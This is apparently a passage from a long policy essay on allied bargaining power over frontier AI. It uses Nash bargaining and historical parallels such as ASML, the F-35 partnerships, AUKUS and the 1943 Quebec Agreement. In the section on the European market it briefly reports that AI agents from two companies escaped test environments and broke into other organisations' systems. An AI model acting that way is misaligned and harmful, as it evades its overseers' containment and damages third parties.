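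The Dutch could not easily threaten anyone, because ASML depends on the United States. It makes EUV machines under a license from the US Department of Energy, and its subsidiary Cymer builds the machines' light source in San Diego. Dylan concludes that an ally has real leverage only if the leading power cannot find a substitute, losing the supply would hurt that power more than the ally, and the ally can survive the response for long enough. ASML meets the first condition but not the second.

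Nash's rule gives the same result. Suppose the ally's threat lowers the American outside option from 70 to 50, as before, but also lowers the ally's own from 15 to −15. The ally then gets 17.5, compared with 22.5 without the threat. Cutting off EUV machines would also hurt other allies, since TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix are among ASML's biggest customers.

These talks are an imperfect test because Washington was asking the Dutch to give up sales to China, and the Dutch were not seeking anything comparable to access to frontier AI. Former American officials may also underestimate, in hindsight, how much they worried about Dutch goodwill. But the restraint they described came from a president who cared about alliances, and one who cared less would have fewer reasons to hold back.

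An ally can also lose leverage by using it. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of some chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, and South Korea responded by building up domestic suppliers, according to the Bennett School (2026), a policy institute at Cambridge University.

guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, accepts that ASML won the Dutch very little, and draws the lesson that allies should pool what they have. A bloc could bring together Dutch machines, Korean memory, Japanese equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, and British expertise in AI security. It would have more ways to withstand American pressure than any one country has.

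### China as the alternative

An ally's threat to stop selling to the United States is more believable if the ally has another buyer. Forethought argues that democracies such as Britain and Japan should help the United States to beat China on AI, but should be willing to switch sides if Washington denies them the access their security requires. Switching would mean selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China in exchange for Chinese AI. The author admits that this is far outside what governments would consider today.

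An ally that just wants to use good models already has a nearly free alternative, because many Chinese developers publish their model weights. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Anthropic's Fable 5 does, though not what its stronger Mythos 5 does. Leicht doubts that Chinese companies will keep giving models away once foreigners depend on them.

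Washington set out to restrict Dutch sales of advanced equipment to China, and its success made ASML's outside option worse. An ally that relies on American troops or intelligence would also risk much more than its access to AI.

### A pooled program without the United States

Allies could also build their own frontier models together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, makes the most detailed argument that they can. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, is one of its 29 authors. It proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with real strengths in AI but too little money and computing power to reach the frontier alone.

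Supporters of pooling resources among allies argue that allies need an alternative to importing American models, which would leave them dependent, because going without would leave them weak. In their view, separate national champions would each pay for the same infrastructure and still fall behind. Sharing the cost of training a model makes sense because that cost is the same however many people later use it. Supporters also hope to attract talent, since 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. However, that figure includes people who have already moved to the United States and would have to want to leave.

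Abecassis and colleagues projected that the most expensive training run would cost $0.5 billion in 2025, $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. The leading chip cluster would cost $5.7 billion to build in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. These estimates already look low. By June 2026 Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, to rent a single cluster from xAI.

Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, counted the rest of what a frontier company needs, including experiments, staff and data centers, and arrived at roughly $500 billion over four years. Leicht warns that the numbers could be far off and expects only the order of magnitude to be right.

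| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| Chips (about 3 million) and data centers | $275–300 bn |
| Payments to limit opposition at home, such as energy subsidies | $80 bn |
| Staff | $65 bn |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 bn |
| Rented and government-owned computing for the first months | $25 bn |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 bn |
| American coding agents, until the project has its own | $3 bn |

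That comes to about $125 billion a year, less than Meta alone planned to spend in 2026. A group of rich countries could afford it, but Leicht does not expect them to, because finance ministries would be borrowing for a speculative venture with no clear customers. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that each six months of delay would add about $100 billion. If everything went well, a frontier model might be ready two years after launch.

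Actual spending is far lower. The German innovation agency SPRIND (2026) chose ten teams in July to build AI labs that can compete with America and China over the next decade. They will share €125 million, less than a thousandth of Leicht's figure.

The European gigafactories are a more serious effort. The European Commission invited bids for up to seven on 30 July 2026, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Public money will cover up to €10 billion, about half from the EU budget, and the Commission hopes private investors will add at least €20 billion. The public share has fallen since the EU announced the plan in February 2025.

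Abecassis and colleagues expected each gigafactory to have more than 100,000 advanced chips. Seven sites of that size would hold about a quarter of the chips in Leicht's estimate, and other users would also want time on them.

Nearly all of those chips will be American. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their plan assumes continued access to them. Japan's new industrial AI venture, Noetra, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which leaves it exposed to American export rules. An allied program would therefore need American permission at the start, when it would be easiest to stop.

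### How far behind an alternative would be

Abecassis and colleagues put the delay between the best closed models and the best open ones at three months in one place and at more than six in another. Leicht's estimate for June 2026 was about four months. The German AI expert Andreas Liebl told The Recursive, a website about European start-ups, that European models trail the large American ones by roughly a year in general intelligence.

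Leicht sees little point in a program that aims to stay a few months behind. If Washington keeps the best models to itself, followers can no longer study them and will fall further back. If it doesn't, allies can buy them. Leicht overlooks the value of a second-best model in a negotiation. An ally that could manage for a year with a weaker model can refuse a bad offer, so the model is useful even if the ally never has to run it. That benefit is worth paying for only while the model is cheap, because the ally keeps half of the value its alternative adds.

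Brookings proposes a narrower plan, in which middle powers would pool their money for models that run hospitals, power grids and factories, where buyers care about who controls the system as well as how capable it is. It would still cost several hundred billion dollars, far more than European governments have raised so far, and China already installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots.

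### The European market

Europe's size as a customer gives it power even if it builds nothing. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

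The first big test may come soon. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, according to Reuters. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents escaped test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers this kind of testing, so the Commission could lose in court.

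The fines are unlikely to worry these companies much. A company with $50 billion in sales would pay at most $1.5 billion, a little over 1 percent of what Anthropic raised on the stock market in November. Keeping a model out of Europe would hurt the companies more, but it would also deprive Europeans of the model. The Commission has been asking Anthropic for access to Mythos, so a threat to ban Anthropic's products is hard to believe. American export controls briefly cut off European users in June, as a Commission ban would. And if the Commission dropped a case in exchange for access, it could no longer claim to enforce the law equally.

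The power to evaluate may prove more useful, because it lets the Commission demand information from the companies without asking Washington. Brookings agrees that the European market has changed how American technology companies behave, but calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management". Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* treats rules that slow the spread of AI as a desperate measure for countries with no better bargaining options.

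Forethought suggests using the market the opposite way. The more an ally uses American AI, the more revenue the companies would lose by cutting it off. But the ally would lose as well, and under Nash's rule the split doesn't change if a breakdown hurts both sides equally. A country whose hospitals and tax offices run on a model would probably suffer more from losing it than the company would from losing one customer.

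### American retaliation

Washington can respond with measures well beyond AI. Brookings expects that it might require licenses for advanced chips, attach conditions to cloud contracts, impose tariffs on semiconductors or use its security relationships to discourage allies from joining a bloc. In the earlier example, the ally could withhold something and got 32.5. If the United States can answer with measures that would cause it a loss of 5 and the ally a loss of 25, the ally's share falls back to 22.5 and it gains nothing from its leverage.

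Leicht proposes that a pooled program prepare a "coercion shield". If Washington blocked chip sales to the program, its members would restrict the machines and materials that American AI needs. The threat would be aimed partly at Nvidia, which depends on those supplies and has more influence with the Trump administration than Anthropic does. Nvidia also benefits from having many customers, so it might argue the allies' case. But Leicht admits that using the members' best assets to protect the program would leave them little to trade for anything else.

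Brookings advises allies against making any threats, arguing that these would provoke the confrontation allies want to avoid. It prefers that they organise their supplies better and let Washington draw its own conclusions. This is probably safer for countries that need American protection, but they would learn how much influence they have only in a crisis.

### Rivalry among allies

A bloc's bargaining power depends on its members' willingness to stay in it. Suppose three allies each supply part of what the United States needs, so together they can win 32.5, or about 11 each. The United States could offer one of them 13 to leave. If the bloc's leverage then collapsed and the three allies' total fell back to 22.5, including the 13, the other two would get less than 5 each. Every member would know this, so each would have a reason to accept such an offer before another did.

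Leicht thinks Britain, Japan and South Korea would be unlikely to join reliably, because they need American security guarantees and may get better terms alone. That leaves the EU, Canada and Australia as a realistic core. To stop members leaving, Leicht would have them commit most of their money and computing power in advance, with no way to take it back. guywj points out that a bloc formed only to bargain could break up the same way, but would be much cheaper to try. If it held together, it could take on the $500 billion program later.

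The Europeans are already competing with one another. According to Brookings, member states argue over which country will host the computing, whose company will lead and who will get the jobs. France at first opposed the EU joining Pax Silica.

Washington may try to discourage a bloc before it forms. A draft State Department letter meant to keep partners out of China's AI organisation would bar them from "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. It does not name China, and Brookings notes that the wording is broad enough to cover an allied AI program unrelated to China. The letter is undated, and Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

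Allies also disagree about the goal. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, calls tying European industry to American AI companies a mistake and expects it to lead to "further capture". Canada is hedging. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*, it is combining its own computing and models with coalitions on particular issues.

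### A widening gap

The United States' bargaining position may strengthen over time. American companies use their best models to help build the next ones, and Anthropic has already limited how outsiders can use its most advanced models to develop competing ones. If these advantages raised what the United States could get alone from 70 to 85, an ally with an outside option of 5 would get 10 instead of 17.5. Forethought therefore urges allies to make their demands early, before the American lead makes their help unnecessary.

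The opposite could also happen for a while. As AI becomes more valuable, so does everything needed to produce it, and Dylan expects ASML to become a key bottleneck that could charge much higher prices. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy 2026) sorts possible futures by how fast AI improves and how far the best models are ahead of cheap alternatives. Supply-chain leverage is useful in almost all of these futures, and most useful when progress is fast and the gap is large. That is also when American security agencies would push hardest to keep the best models in the United States.

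How long an ally can hold out for better terms depends on how hard its contribution is to replace. The Netherlands can probably wait years, because extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography took about two decades and tens of billions of dollars to develop, and Canon's attempts at a cheaper method that stamps circuits onto silicon have not yet produced a replacement. A country that offers only land and electricity may lose its leverage as soon as another country offers to build faster.

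## Does a share of the cost buy a share of the decisions?

Under Nash's rule, an ally gets nothing extra for money that the United States could raise elsewhere. Weapons programs can be used to check this, because allied governments have helped pay for American designs for decades and many of the agreements are public. The largest example is the F-35 fighter, a case of co-development, in which several states pay for the design of one system. For comparison, Australia is paying to expand American submarine yards under AUKUS, and Japan helped design the SM-3 Block IIA, a missile that shoots down other missiles.

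### What the F-35 partners paid

The F-35 began in the 1990s as the Joint Strike Fighter, one design in three versions for the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps. In 1994 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, opposed giving other countries more than a limited part in the development. *International Armament Cooperative Programs* (Di Domenico 2006), a study by a US Air Force officer, recounts that the board thought joint projects tended to produce "expense and bad feelings". The Pentagon went ahead anyway, hoping to share the cost and sell more aircraft.

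It offered partnership at three levels, according to how much each country paid. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, lists the payments for the design and testing phase:

| Country | Level | Payment | Share of phase | Aircraft it expected to buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | – | $28,565 m | 86.3% | 2,443 |
| Britain | I | $2,056 m | 6.2% | 150 |
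| Italy | II | $1,028 m | 3.1% | 131 |
| Netherlands | II | $800 m | 2.4% | 85 |
| Turkey | III | $175 m | 0.5% | 100 |
| Australia | III | $144 m | 0.4% | 100 |
| Norway | III | $122 m | 0.4% | 48 |
| Denmark | III | $110 m | 0.3% | 48 |
| Canada | III | $100 m | 0.3% | 60 |

The Pentagon had wanted 10 percent from Britain, which did not have the money. The Pentagon accepted less in return for concessions on Britain's rights over project equipment and over sales to other countries, then lowered its targets for the other partners in proportion. Britain's payment would have been almost a tenth of the $21.2 billion that officials in 1996 expected this phase to cost. By 2003 the estimate was $33.1 billion, and Britain was not obliged to raise its payment to match.

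### What each level bought

GAO counted ten British posts in the program office, some of them senior. Di Domenico counts 30 for Britain and ten for Italy. British officials helped decide which features were worth their cost and helped choose Lockheed Martin over Boeing to build the aircraft. The five countries at the lowest level got one post each and no direct vote on what the aircraft should be able to do. The size of a country's planned order did not affect its level. Turkey and Australia each expected to buy more aircraft than the Netherlands, but each contributed less than a quarter as much money and ranked below it.

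Britain got its military needs into the F-35's requirements document, but it is hard to tell how much this changed the aircraft. A Canadian official told parliament that the partners' needs were one reason for the three versions (testimony on openparliament.ca). But Britain and the US Marines both wanted the short take-off version, and Congress had already merged the Marines' project into the program in 1994, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* (2022). A partner with a requirement that nobody else shared had to pay for it alone.

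Access to information depended much less on money. By 2003 partner staff at every level could use most of the program's unclassified database, which covered design, costs and schedules. Some files were for Americans only, and Lockheed Martin restricted access to its own document library. The Netherlands Court of Audit reported in *Stricter checks of JSF invoices* (2018) that for years the program office did not give the partners American audit reports on the manufacturers' invoices. American auditors had found errors in the costs passed on to partners. The Dutch defence minister had to make separate agreements with the manufacturers so that auditors could see the information.

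### Votes and deadlocks

In 2006 a single agreement on production, maintenance and upgrades replaced the separate deals that each Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) partner had made with the Pentagon. Tom Burbage of Lockheed Martin told Canadian members of parliament in 2010 that it made all nine nations "equal", according to openparliament.ca. On paper, they were equal on the program's steering board. The JSF Executive Steering Board's *Decision Memorandum # 5* (2008) changed the timing of Dutch and American orders, and representatives of all nine countries signed that they "mutually consent". Denmark planned to buy 48 aircraft and the United States 2,443, but each had one signature.

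However, they were consenting to a table of estimates. A clause of the 2006 agreement, quoted on openparliament.ca, leaves actual purchases to each country's own laws and procurement decisions. The board could not make Canada buy an aircraft or stop the US Congress from cutting an order. In later testimony on openparliament.ca, a Canadian official praised the partners' "collective voice with industry", which may be the board's more practical use.

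After 2006, a partner's development payments could still affect when its orders were filled. Law Insider's *Common use of CONTRACTING PROVISIONS Clause in Contracts* reproduces clauses that evidently come from the same agreement. They put partners ahead of other customers. If the factories cannot meet all the partners' orders, priority follows each country's share of the development payments unless the board decides otherwise. The US also needs a partner's approval before it awards a contract at that partner's expense.

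A 2014 agreement on combat testing, published in the U.S. Department of State's *Joint Strike Fighter Program* (2014), sets up a committee with three votes, two American and one British. The United States was to pay up to $449 million of a maximum $551 million, or 82 percent. Britain was to pay 8 percent, the Netherlands 7 percent and Australia 3 percent. The Netherlands was to pay five sixths as much as Britain and provide the same number of test aircraft, but its delegate had no vote.

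The rule for deadlocks probably matters more than the votes. If the committee cannot agree in time, testing continues under the director, an American officer. In Intelsat, by contrast, a large enough minority could stop a decision. Still, nobody can raise a country's contribution without its written consent, and even the non-voting delegates must approve the financial procedures and the posts for their own staff.

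### Overruns and contracts

That protection costs the United States money. GAO found in 2003 that partners did not have to share cost increases, so the United States might have to pay for almost all of any overrun. The partners had paid nothing toward the rise in development costs from $21.2 billion to $33.1 billion, because the Pentagon had ordered the changes that caused it. Development later cost more than $50 billion, and the partners' original $4.5 billion would have covered less than a tenth of that.

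The Dutch payment under the 2006 agreement had a similar limit of €359 million in 2006 prices. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *The Dutch financial contributions to the JSF programme* notes that the United States has to cover development overruns but is also better placed to control costs. That arrangement is more coherent than Japan's investment memorandum, under which the United States chooses the projects and Japan bears most of the risk.

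Partners would pay more for every aircraft they bought if the unit price rose, and a delay could leave them without aircraft they had planned around. The Pentagon could also penalise a partner that refused to share a legitimate cost increase by cutting its income from sales to other countries, charging it more for development or, at worst, excluding it from the next phase.

Many governments cared more about contracts than about votes. In the Eurofighter program, each country's companies got work in proportion to the number of aircraft it was buying. The Pentagon thought such quotas raised costs, so on the F-35 Lockheed Martin was to choose suppliers on price and quality. GAO reported that partners broadly accepted this, though some said political support at home would depend on winning contracts worth about as much as they had paid. Most could leave the development phase if the work disappointed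 them.

Lockheed Martin did not always keep to the principle. It signed agreements with some partners about the contracts they could bid for, and in at least one case it promised a foreign company work that would cover much of what that company's country expected to earn. Pentagon officials said they did not know exactly what these agreements contained, but supported using them to win over partners. Italy, the Netherlands and Norway also agreed in 2007 to help one another win work, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit. The Netherlands got the engine maintenance work it wanted, and Italy got the assembly plant it wanted, although it had to build the plant itself.

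### Britain, Israel and control of the aircraft

Britain's posts in the F-35 program office did not guarantee it the means to repair and modify its own aircraft. American export rules determine which stealth and software secrets can go abroad, and program officials cannot waive them. By 2006 British ministers feared that Washington would withhold technology they needed to keep the F-35 in service. In March 2006 Paul Drayson, the minister for defence procurement, told US senators that Britain could not buy the aircraft without that technology.

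AIN's *JSF Partners Craft Technology MOU* reported that the program was already planning new technology-sharing agreements, partly to calm British fears. In May President Bush and Prime Minister Blair announced that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade and maintain the aircraft independently. Drayson signed the production agreement on 12 December, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DOD, U.K. sign next stage Joint Strike Fighter agreement*. Britain had leverage as the largest foreign contributor and the biggest expected foreign customer among the partners. But it was planning new aircraft carriers around the F-35, so leaving the program would have been hard.

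The assurance Britain received did not include the source code, the instructions engineers use to build and change the software. In 2009 the Pentagon confirmed that no partner would get it. Britain, Australia and Canada share a laboratory that prepares mission data, the files that help the aircraft recognise enemy radars. Their own staff work there, but it is on an American air base in Florida. The agreement also promised a choice of engines, but that ended in 2011, when the United States stopped paying for the alternative that Rolls-Royce was helping to develop.

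Israel never became a partner in the F-35 program. GAO describes it as a "security cooperation participant" with limited access to information and no staff in the program office. Yet Israel has its own version of the aircraft, the F-35I, with Israeli electronic-warfare systems, command systems and weapons, and it does much of the heavy maintenance at home. Israel paid little toward the design, and American military aid has paid for its aircraft, so it probably got these terms through its security relationship with the United States, its support in Congress and its skill in military electronics. It still depends on American engines and spare parts, but on some points it has more freedom than Britain, which paid $2 billion toward the design.

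### Turkey's removal

Partner status did not keep Turkey in the F-35 program after it bought the S-400, a Russian air defence system whose radar might help Russia learn how to detect the F-35. After the first S-400 parts arrived in July 2019, the White House declared that Turkey's "continued involvement with the F-35" was impossible. By then Turkish companies were making nearly 900 F-35 parts, including centre fuselages and cockpit displays, according to Janes. American manufacturers were to replace them first, with companies from other partner countries joining gradually.

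Turkey had signed the same 2006 F-35 agreement as the other eight countries, and the program's steering board had a practice of getting all nine signatures. This did not protect Turkey, because the other eight, including the United States, signed a new agreement without it. The United States ended the old agreement and formally notified Turkey in April 2021, according to Duvar English's *US officially notifies Turkey of removal from F-35 program*.

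Supplying parts gave Turkish companies some extra time in the F-35 program. DefenseMirror's *F-35 Jet Partner Nations Sign New Agreement Minus Turkey* reports that they made 817 of about 24,000 types of airframe part and 188 of about 3,000 types of engine part, and would continue to supply them through 2022. But this did not save Turkey from removal, because others could learn to make the parts. Turkey has received none of the 100 aircraft it planned to buy.

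Congress has since barred any transfer of F-35s to Turkey unless it gives up the S-400. Turkey reportedly wants to rejoin, and Russia may buy the system back, according to the Middle East Forum's *The U.S. Needs a Coherent F-35 Policy*. *Still a Flight Risk* (2026), from JINSA, a Washington think tank that promotes defence ties with Israel, opposes giving Turkey the aircraft, partly because of President Erdoğan's threats against Israel and Greece. Its objections go well beyond the S-400, so settling that dispute might not be enough for Turkey to get the aircraft.

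### The worries of 2025

Turkey had defied a clear warning, but in March 2025 governments that had done nothing similar also began to worry, after President Trump suspended military aid and intelligence for Ukraine. Rumours spread that the United States could disable foreign F-35s with a "kill switch". The Pentagon denied that one existed, and nobody has produced evidence of it.

The F-35 program runs maintenance as a worldwide system instead of leaving it to each country, so operators depend on a shared stock of spare parts and on American software updates and mission data. Without them, an air force could keep flying for a while, but with fewer working aircraft and increasingly outdated information about the enemy. Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, said he regretted his part in choosing the F-35. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, ordered a review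 of his country's plan to buy 88 of the aircraft, when it had committed money for only the first 16.

Canada's review was a stronger move than Jarlov's regret because Canada still had orders to cancel. A smaller production run makes each aircraft more expensive, so each partner's planned purchases affect all the others. After American budget cuts in the 2010s, the steering committee considered paying partners to keep to their plans, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A country loses most of this leverage once it has received its aircraft and retired the old ones.

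### AUKUS

Australia has received less for its payments so far than the F-35 partners had at a similar stage. Under AUKUS it plans to buy at least three American nuclear-powered submarines from the early 2030s. It has promised $3 billion to the American submarine industry and planned to pay $2 billion of that by the end of 2025. American yards have recently completed little more than one attack submarine a year, while the US Navy wants two, so the money supports production that the United States badly needs to increase.

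Australia's share of the cost does not guarantee it a submarine. Under the American law of December 2023 that authorises the sale, the president must certify to Congress, at least 270 days before a transfer, that the transfer will not degrade American undersea capabilities. The president must also certify that the United States is investing enough in its shipyards to meet its own needs and Australia's. The president who takes office in 2029 will probably have to make that judgment. A Pentagon review of the AUKUS pact ended in December 2025 with the United States still committed to it, but that does not settle whether a future president will certify a transfer.

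Australia does benefit in the meantime, as its sailors train on American submarines and its workers learn to maintain them at the naval shipyard in Hawaii. But if American shipyards are still behind schedule in 2031, Australia will have helped expand an industry whose submarines the United States may decide to keep. A formal vote would not help Australia much, because the United States may need the submarines itself.

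### The SM-3 Block IIA

Japan has a firmer right over a smaller project. In 2006 Japan and the United States agreed to develop the SM-3 Block IIA, a larger version of an American interceptor that ships fire at ballistic missiles in space. Working with the American company Raytheon, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries designed the nose cone and the rocket motors for the upper two stages. Japan planned to pay at least $1 billion, a far larger share of the cost than any F-35 partner's.

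The United States needs Japan's prior consent to transfer the missile to another country. This mattered when the United States wanted to use the missile to defend Europe, including from a base in Poland. In 2011 ministers from both countries set out when Japan might agree. A transfer must support Japan's security or contribute to international peace, and the recipient must have adequate safeguards against passing the missile on.

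Japan's position was strong partly because its policy at the time banned almost all arms exports, so its negotiators could credibly say they had no authority to let the United States send Japanese rocket motors wherever it liked. They also settled this before the design work, when the United States still needed Japan to build the missile. Britain, by contrast, made concessions on sales to other countries because it was short of money.

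Japan's right to refuse transfers is narrow, and gives it no say in when the US Navy fires its own missiles. Japan is not publicly known to have refused a transfer, so nobody knows how it would fare if Washington pressed hard for one.

### What each contribution bought

The F-35 partners received staff posts and information in return for funding the program early, while the design could still change. Later customers could not become partners, however many jets they ordered. Japan plans to buy 147 F-35s, more than Britain, but Lockheed Martin's *Strengthening Global Airpower* lists it as a foreign military sales customer, which buys through the US government, not a partner.

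Countries that placed orders had some influence over price and schedule until they took delivery. Japan got a right of refusal because it supplied technology that was difficult to replace. Other companies could make Turkey's parts, so its suppliers got only a few years of extra work. Israel, whose advantages were mostly political, got the most flexible terms. No partner had a vote that could stop the United States from doing something it was determined to do.

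The partners' money therefore bought them some influence, but much less than a proportional share of the decisions. A Canadian official told parliament that about 100 of the program office's 1,700 staff came from partner countries, according to openparliament.ca. That is about 6 percent of the staff, whereas the partners had originally agreed to pay 14 percent of the development bill.

### How AI differs

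The eight F-35 partners together expected to buy 23 percent of the aircraft and planned their orders decades ahead. Allied governments have no comparable orders to offer an AI company. A government that spent $1 billion a year with a company selling $50 billion worth of AI annually would account for 2 percent of its sales. The government could cancel next month, but so could any other customer, and losing that revenue would have little effect on the company.

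F-35 partners also signed with the Pentagon, which was paying Lockheed Martin and could reward it for treating them well. Under the development contract, Lockheed could earn almost $2.5 billion in fees, depending on how officials judged its work. For one period in 2002 and 2003, officials told Lockheed they would consider whether companies from partner countries were getting a fair chance to compete. Washington has no such fee to withhold from Anthropic or OpenAI, because it did not commission their general models. An allied government that wants a promise about what either company trains or releases would need a contract with that company or an American law that binds it.

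A say in the design of an AI model would also lose most of its value much sooner than a say in the design of a fighter jet. The F-35's production agreement runs until 2052, so a requirement that Britain got into the design in the 1990s can be useful for half a century. AI companies replace their best models within months, so an ally would need a lasting role in the decisions about each new one. This is much harder to obtain than a line in a requirements document, because the leader has to agree to give up some control repeatedly.

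An F-35 is also in its owner's possession, and if American support stops, it becomes less useful over months. A government that uses a model on an American company's servers can lose access the day the US restricts it, as the American restrictions of June 2026 showed. A government that held the model weights would be in roughly the same position as an F-35 owner whose updates have stopped.

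## Can a junior partner's veto last?

From August 1943 until January 1948, Britain held a written American promise not to use the atomic bomb against any other country without British consent, a kind of veto that no F-35 partner ever got. This is the closest historical parallel to a safety veto over an ally's most powerful technology. The American and British governments have since released many of the papers that show how Britain won this right, used it and gave it up.

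### Why Britain could ask

In 1941 Britain's MAUD committee of scientists concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible. Its report helped persuade Washington to speed up American research, and President Roosevelt suggested a joint effort that autumn. The British hesitated, partly because they believed they were ahead. By the end of 1942 the American project had overtaken theirs, and its managers stopped sharing anything that Britain could not use during the war.

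Prime Minister Winston Churchill spent much of 1943 trying to restart the exchange. He could offer first-rate scientists and hint that Britain would otherwise build its own plants, diverting resources from the common war effort. Roosevelt's wish to please his closest ally also helped. The two leaders signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) on 19 August. According to its preamble, pooling British and American scientists would produce the bomb sooner, and the United States had borne most of the expense because duplicating large plants would waste resources.

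Roosevelt and Churchill promised never to use the bomb against each other, not to use it against anyone else "without each other's consent", and not to tell others about it unless both agreed. In return, Churchill gave up any claim to postwar industrial or commercial benefits beyond what the American president considered fair. This concession was meant to reassure American officials, who had suspected that Britain mainly wanted a head start in nuclear power. Churchill told Parliament in 1954 that he had been sure the United States would never want to keep a commercial monopoly (Hansard, 1954).

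The Combined Policy Committee in Washington had three American members, two British and one Canadian. It agreed on the program of work, divided up scarce materials and interpreted the agreement. The committee had no voting rule and answered to the governments, so it could not overrule any of them. American and British scientists working on the same problems were to share everything, but information about designing and running large plants depended on separate arrangements that the committee had to approve. Britain therefore had the weakest right to the information it would need most if it ever built a bomb alone.

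### The consent of July 1945

Britain used its right of consent once, to approve the use of atomic bombs against Japan. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009) describes how Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson, a British member of the Combined Policy Committee, warned London on 30 April 1945 that the Americans would soon need an answer. Churchill and Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the project, discussed the proper form for giving consent, and Churchill initialled the text on 1 July. Wilson told the committee on 4 July, and it took note, according to its minutes (Combined Policy Committee, 1945). The consent covered every atomic attack on Japan, with no limit on targets or numbers.

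Historians disagree about why Britain consented so easily. Britain's official historians thought ministers knew their opinion hardly counted and hoped that agreeing would keep American help coming after the war. Others argue that Churchill actively wanted the Americans to use the bomb because it would strengthen both countries against the Soviet Union.

Hymans adds that Churchill kept the project so secret that almost nobody could object. Anderson, the ambassador Lord Halifax and the science adviser Lord Cherwell all had doubts about the Americans' plans. Halifax went to the US secretary of war to suggest giving Japan 48 hours' warning. Clement Attlee, who replaced Churchill as prime minister eleven days before Hiroshima, later said he had known "absolutely nothing" about the weapon.

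Because Churchill agreed, nobody knows whether a refusal would have stopped the Americans. Cherwell had written in March that he did not think Britain could intervene in their debate about using the bomb. But the Americans did ask for Britain's consent and received it a month before the attack, so in 1945 they were treating the promise as a real obligation.

### Secrecy and the McMahon Act

The promise depended heavily on the two men who had made it. Roosevelt died in April 1945 and Churchill lost office in July. Neither Parliament nor Congress had seen the text. Attlee said in Parliament in April 1954 that even the British War Cabinet had learned only that there was some agreement with the Americans, without the details, and Churchill did not disagree. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had also signed a note promising full collaboration after the war until both sides agreed to end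 it. The Americans could not find their copy for years because someone had filed it with naval papers.

In November 1945 Attlee, President Truman and the Canadian prime minister signed a short memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, an internal history by the State Department's atomic energy adviser, Arneson, describes how they soon disagreed about what this meant. Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own wartime projects to help the common effort and now deserved help with its reactors. Truman replied that he had meant only basic science and would not have knowingly signed anything more. American officials also worried about plutonium plants in a country so exposed to attack, and about having to register a new agreement publicly at the United Nations.

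Congress then wrote the refusal into law. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, usually called the McMahon Act, banned exchanges with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It also created a category of secret "restricted data" that covered weapons, with penalties up to death for passing it on with intent to harm the United States. Only treaties or agreements that the Senate or Congress approved after the Act became law could override it, so a secret promise between two wartime leaders had no standing under it.

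Churchill told the Commons in 1954 that he had shown Senator McMahon the Quebec Agreement two years earlier, and that McMahon had said there would have been no McMahon Act if he and his colleagues had seen it. Attlee replied that the Truman administration had been "fully prepared" to honour its commitments until the Senate obstructed it. Arneson's history does not support Attlee. The talks had reached stalemate by the summer of 1946, before the Act passed, because the administration itself did not want to share what Britain was asking for. Keeping the agreement secret did real damage, but disclosing it might not have saved the exchange.

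### What Britain received in 1948

The McMahon Act cut off information but left the consent clause alone, and the clause survived for another 17 months. In November 1947 the US defense secretary, James Forrestal, met two influential Republican senators who had learned of the clause, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper. Forrestal's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a State Department official saying at the meeting that the department wanted to scrap the clause and get Britain's uranium.

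Britain still held about 3,200 tons of uranium that the United States badly needed. The two countries had been splitting new ore equally since July 1946, but British reactors were not ready to use their half, while the American bomb program was running short.

But Britain needed American money even more, because it was short of dollars and was counting on the Marshall Plan, the American program to rebuild Europe. Vandenberg said he would feel bound to propose conditions on aid to Britain if the talks failed. In *The Acting Secretary of State to the Secretary of State, in London*, sent that December, Lovett (1947) asked Secretary of State George Marshall to tell the British foreign secretary that Washington had brought the talks forward because some members of Congress were linking uranium to the aid bill. When a member of Parliament asked in 1954 whether giving up the veto had been a condition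 of Marshall aid, Churchill avoided the question, according to Hansard. These documents show pressure and a deadline, but they don't show that aid was explicitly conditional on giving up the veto.

On 7 January 1948 the Combined Policy Committee adopted a "modus vivendi", or working arrangement, that replaced the Quebec Agreement and ended the consent clause. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State*, reported to Congress that the United States would get all of the Belgian Congo's uranium for two years and could also draw on Britain's idle stockpile. Before the talks, the British cabinet had instructed its negotiators not to ship any uranium.

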